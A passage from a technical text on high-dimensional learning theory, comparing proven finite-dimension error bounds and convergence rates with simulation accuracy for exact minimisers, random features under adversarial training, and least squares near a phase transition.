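Most of the limit theorems state only that the errors converge, but Sabelli also gives a rate. Over any fixed length of training, the learning curve differs from its limit by at most a constant times d^(−a), for any a below 1/2, as long as w stays bounded and away from points where the loss is not differentiable. With a close to 1/2, increasing d a hundredfold shrinks this bound nearly tenfold.

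For exact minimisers, Gordon's theorem bounds fluctuations in the value of the objective at every n and d, but bounds on m and q have to be derived from these. Suppose the normalised minimum is within about 1/√d of its limit and the objective grows quadratically around the minimiser. A discrepancy of size a in m or q then raises the objective by about a², so this argument rules out only discrepancies larger than about d^(−1/4). At d = 1000 that is 0.18, compared with 0.03 for d^(−1/2). Agreement at this dimension is usually better than this bound implies.

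The difference between the proved error bounds and the accuracy seen in simulations is largest for random features. Hassani and Javanmard replace each example's attack strength by a common value, and bound the share of examples for which this is inaccurate by a constant times 1/√log(d/log²d). Without the constant, this is about 0.8 at d = 100 and 0.34 at d = 1,000,000. Another step has an error bound proportional to log(d)/d^(1/6), which is above 1 at both sizes. Yet their simulations at d = 100 lie close to the limiting curves.

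The dimension required for accurate predictions also depends on how close the problem is to a phase transition. Ordinary least squares illustrates this, because its excess error is known exactly both at finite size and in the limit. At α = 2 and σ = 1, the limit is 1 and the exact value at d = 20 is 1.05. At α = 1.1, the limit is 10, while the exact value is 10.5 at d = 200 and 20 at d = 20. Some discrepancies fade even more slowly. For example, the interpolation threshold of adversarial regression goes to zero only like 1/√log n.
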